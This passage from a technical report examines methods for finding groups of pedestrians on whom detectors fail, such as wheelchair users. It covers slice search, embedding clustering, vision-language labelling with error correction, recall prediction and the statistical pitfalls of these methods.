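| Clear daylight | 9,700 | 5% | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Rain or darkness | 250 | 36% | 4.66 | 1.95 | 2.71 |
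| Wheelchair users | 50 | 70% | 9.95 | 9.95 | 0.00 |

Wheelchair users have by far the highest miss rate, but the penalty for their small number almost exactly cancels its effect on their score. The ranking is sensitive to the weight. At 0.97, wheelchair users would rank first, with a score of 4.2 against 3.6 for rain or darkness. At 0.5, both slices would score far below zero and SliceLine would return neither.

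Even with a higher weight, SliceLine's default settings would exclude the wheelchair users. The minimum slice size is 32 rows or 1% of the table, whichever is larger, so in this example a slice needs at least 100 people. Ten times as much data with the same mix of people wouldn't help, because the table would have 500 wheelchair users but the minimum would rise to 1,000. In the table with 192 million rows, only 209 of about 76 million single-label slices were large enough to search.

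A size limit speeds up the search and excludes very small slices, which can have high miss rates by chance. A developer can lower the limit, but adding people to the slice is better because it also makes the miss rate more certain. If the developer staged recordings of another 100 wheelchair users and the detector missed 70% of them too, the slice would score 5.6 and rank first. Without such recordings, the developer needs to list rare groups as separate slices, regardless of what the search returns.

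The same problem affects newer methods. *HiBug2* (2025) also searches combinations of labels and drops every slice with fewer images than a set minimum.

Software can calculate some labels from the image and the bounding boxes. In *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, Smajić (2022) examined 21 possible influences on six detectors and judged that 16 limited detection. The strongest included how much of the person was hidden, how sharply their outline stood out and the ratio of their box's width to its height. Few people listing road conditions would think of the last two. A search by box shape might find wheelchair users even if nobody had labelled them as such, since their boxes are unusually wide for their height.

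### Searching without labels

When images have no labels, a search can group them by their embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. Similar images usually have similar embeddings. The search then looks for groups in which the model being tested makes many errors.

*The Spotlight* (2021) introduced a method that searches for weak slices using embeddings from the last layers of the model under test. The method returns groups of images without descriptions, so a person has to look through each group and work out what the images have in common.

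*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a text description of each slice it finds. It uses embeddings from a model such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. CLIP converts both images and phrases into embeddings, and an image and a phrase that match have similar embeddings. Domino groups images by their embeddings, their correct labels and the tested model's predictions, then describes each group with the phrases whose embeddings are closest to it.

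Eyuboglu and colleagues tested such methods on 1,235 cases they had built, each with a model known to do badly on at least one slice. Domino recovered the known slices in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Domino also generated the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases. The researchers judged each group by the ten images that fitted it best, so a success did not require finding every image in the slice.

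These results provide little direct evidence about pedestrians, because the data were celebrity portraits, everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The rare slices in the test cases made up between 1% and 10% of their class. The wheelchair users in the invented example are rarer, at 0.5% of pedestrians, so the methods might recover fewer slices of that size.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) shows why a group of errors can be hard to use. It compares methods on a model that was supposed to recognise a person in each of 202,599 celebrity portraits. The model was right in 94% of them, but it often classified people in hats as objects. Domino's first group contained 64% of all the model's misses, but its descriptions, such as "a band photo of a person", were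 too broad for a developer to know which images to collect. Spotlight's first group had an error rate of 92%, but the researchers could not tell what distinguished its 4,050 images. A third method, SVM FD, correctly described its group as people wearing hats.

The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' own method, which searches over listed labels. They judged the other methods partly by how well the groups those methods found matched the weakest slices on that list, so a group with a real but unlisted weakness would score badly. They acknowledge that the methods without labels could find more novel problems.

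*CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by concepts that people can name, to make the groups easier to understand. In one test on images of handwritten digits, a flexible way of grouping the errors was up to ten percentage points more accurate than a simpler one. Pedestrians in traffic are a much harder case because light, clothing, posture and distance vary at once.

### Labels from a vision-language model

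Another approach uses a model to label the images, then searches over those labels. A tester describes each possible value of an attribute in words, such as "adult" or "young", and the model assigns the closest description to each image. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses large language models to label data by any criterion the user writes. Testing a new suspicion therefore takes less work, but a person still has to come up with it.

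Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP to label pedestrians in three datasets, one of which, RailSem19, shows railway scenes. They cropped each pedestrian out of the image, left out those who covered few pixels, and had CLIP label age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and whether the image was blurry. They then ran SliceLine on these labels and the results of one model per dataset.

The researchers also checked 60 images for each label by hand. The table shows the precision of some of the labels, which is the share of people given a label whom it correctly described.

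| Label | BDD100K | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Young | 69% | 56% | 42% |
| Female | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| Dark skin | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| Construction worker | not used | not used | 65% |

CLIP dates from 2021, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. But CLIP's labels were least reliable for groups that a safety test most needs to check, and this would still matter if it were also true of a newer model. The researchers' list had no label for wheelchairs or other mobility aids, so the search could not have returned people who use them as a slice.

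### How wrong labels blur a slice

Wrong labels mix other people into a slice and pull its miss rate towards the average. If $p$ is the precision of the label, the miss rate that the tester observes is

$$e_{\text{observed}} = p\,e_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,e_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $e_{\text{right}}$ is the miss rate for people who fit the label and $e_{\text{wrong}}$ is the rate for those who received it by mistake. Suppose that a detector misses 70% of wheelchair users and 6% of everyone else, and that only 42% of the people labelled as wheelchair users really are. The observed miss rate is then 33%, less than half the true one.

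The celebrity portraits also have human labels. By those labels, the slice of women in hats had 2,947 images, and the model failed to recognise 69% of them. With CLIP's labels, the slice grew to 7,393 images and its observed error rate fell to 38%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues corrected for this with an estimate of the true rate:

$$e_S \approx \frac{q\,e_{\text{with}}-(1-p)\,e_{\text{without}}}{p+q-1}$$

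Here $e_{\text{with}}$ and $e_{\text{without}}$ are the miss rates for people with and without the label, and $q$ is the share of those without the label who really don't belong in the slice. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38% to 61%, much closer to the true figure. In a simulation with poor labels, it also helped the search recover most of the weak slices, though it added some false ones.

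The correction assumes that the detector performs equally well on people CLIP labels correctly and people it labels incorrectly. That is doubtful in traffic, where the same darkness or blur may cause both models to make errors. If CLIP recognises only the wheelchair users who are easy to see, the ones the detector misses will be counted among the other pedestrians. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption did not always hold.

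The correction also becomes unstable when the labels are poor, which casts doubt on one of the main pedestrian results. On BDD100K, a Faster R-CNN had an average miss rate of 5.7%, and all five of its weakest slices included the label "not blurry". This is odd, since people should be easier to detect in a sharp image. But only 48% of the people CLIP labelled "not blurry" were in fact not blurry, and 71% of those it labelled "blurry" were in fact blurry. The correction's denominator is therefore 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, so it magnifies any difference between the two groups about fivefold, including one due to chance.

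The weakest of these slices was people who were partly hidden and not blurry, with a corrected miss rate of 22%. The effect of being partly hidden is more believable than the effect of blur, because the dataset's human annotators supplied those labels and other studies also found that hidden people are harder to detect. In RailSem19, the corrected error rate for young people with dark skin was 100%. That figure depends on two labels that were correct only 42% and 56% of the time, so a developer should treat it as a reason to check the images rather than as a measurement.

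### Predicting recall in new conditions

Searches of past results do not show how a detector will perform in a city where it has never driven. O'Brien and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with Network Generalization Prediction, the reweighting method described near the start of this report. It needs an estimate of how often each condition occurs in the new place, but no labelled images from there.

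Their software chose the conditions itself from the available labels. For each label $C$, it calculated how much information the label gave about whether the detector missed a person, then subtracted what the label shared with those already chosen:

$$\Delta I(C) = I(L,C)-\sum_k I(C_k,C)$$

$L$ records whether the detector missed the person, and the $C_k$ are the labels already chosen. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The six best labels were image brightness, whether the person was in the road, the type of street scene, the number of people in the road, the time of day and the brightness of the person's box. Weather was not among them, perhaps partly because many of BDD100K's "rainy" images show only a wet road.

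To decide how many labels to use, the researchers then split the 10,000 test images in half at random 50 times and predicted the recall in one half from the results in the other. Three labels gave the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points.

This way of choosing labels also favours common conditions, because mutual information is an average over all pedestrians. In the invented test set, knowing whether it is rainy or dark gives about 1.5 times as much information about misses as knowing whether someone uses a wheelchair, although the detector misses wheelchair users almost twice as often.

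When O'Brien and colleagues applied the method to 70,000 other BDD100K images, the predicted recall differed from the measured recall by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for people outside the road, and mostly by 2 to 5 points for people in it. The predictions for people in the road were all too low, which is safer than overestimating recall. The one large error was for big groups in the road at night, a category with only one image.

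The 70,000 images came from the same dataset as the test images, so the test changed the mix of conditions but not the labelling rules. The larger errors on JAAD and Cityscapes better indicate what to expect with a different camera. The forecast for Cityscapes was too optimistic, and a developer who relied on it might have approved a detector that missed more people than the limit allowed.

A prediction can also fail when the listed conditions are the same but the people differ. Two districts with the same brightness and street types would get the same prediction, even if one had a care home where many residents used wheelchairs. The thresholds that Taylor and colleagues set in 2026 for each type of weather have a similar limit, since each works only for new images of the same kind.

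### Generated test images

An image generator can produce images of conditions for which a tester has no photographs. Gannamaneni and colleagues describe PromptAttack, a method based on this idea that Metzen and colleagues published in 2023. It combines listed properties into descriptions, generates images from them, and looks for the combinations on which a model fails. Applied to pedestrians, it could produce as many images of a wheelchair user in the dark as of someone walking in daylight, so the test would not underrepresent rare groups.

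However, the generated images may themselves cause the errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that they can differ from real images in ways that bias the result, so their own method uses existing test images. For example, the detector did worst on snow in the DALL-E 2 images described earlier, but best on snow in real images. The generator may also leave out part of the description or draw a wheelchair that could not exist.

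A tester can check for some of these problems by generating a matching image of a walking person, as with staged images of wheelchair users. Someone also needs to confirm that each image fits its description.

### Chance findings

The more slices a method searches, the more of them will look weak by chance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) identified this problem in Slice Finder, an earlier search method. Nine yes-or-no labels, used one or two at a time, already produce 162 slices.

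In most of their tests on real images, Gannamaneni and colleagues counted a slice as weak only if its error rate was at least 1.5 times the average. Suppose the true miss rate is 6.1% and a slice contains 100 people. Chance alone will produce ten or more misses, enough to exceed that cutoff, about 8% of the time. A search through 162 slices of this size would therefore report about 14 weak slices even if the detector had no real weakness. Many of them would overlap, so the same misses could appear under "women", "dark clothing" and "women in dark clothing" and look like separate evidence of weakness.

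Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false findings unlikely in SliceLine because it sets a minimum slice size, returns a short list and leaves a person to inspect the results. The minimum size helps, but when a search covers many slices, those that score high by chance end up on the short list. Slice Finder instead tests whether each slice's errors are significantly higher and adjusts for the number of slices tested.

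The most reliable way to check a weak slice is to find it in one set of data and measure it in another. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this when they tested Domino, learning its slices from validation data and then applying them to separate test data. Splitting the data leaves few examples of rare kinds of pedestrians. If there are 50 wheelchair users, for example, an even split leaves 25 for each step.

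### Repairing a weak slice

A developer who finds a weak slice can train the detector on more examples of it, but needs different people for finding the weakness, repairing it and testing the repair. Splitting 50 wheelchair users this way would leave about 17 for each step. Even if the repaired detector found all 17 in the test, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate was below about 16%.

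New recordings can also make a useless repair look successful. A search picks out slices with unusually high miss rates, some of which are partly due to bad luck. When the detector is tested on new pedestrians, the miss rate will usually fall towards its true value even if the detector has not changed. The developer can account for this by running the old detector on the new recordings too, and measuring the repair's effect as the difference between the two versions' miss rates.

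The developer should then search all the slices again, because a fix for one group can widen the gap for another. This happened to people seen from the side in the pose study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues.

### People absent from the data

None of these searches can find a weakness for a kind of person who never appears in the test data. They also cannot find one for people whom the annotators overlooked, because those errors are not recorded. *The Spotlight* acknowledges that its method can show that a systematic error exists but cannot prove that a model has none.

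Image generators can produce cases missing from the existing data, but, like simulations, they will probably leave out someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair unless a tester thinks to ask for it. Developers can learn of such cases from disabled people, road workers and crossing guards, or from crash reports and complaints, then record them and add them to the list of slices.
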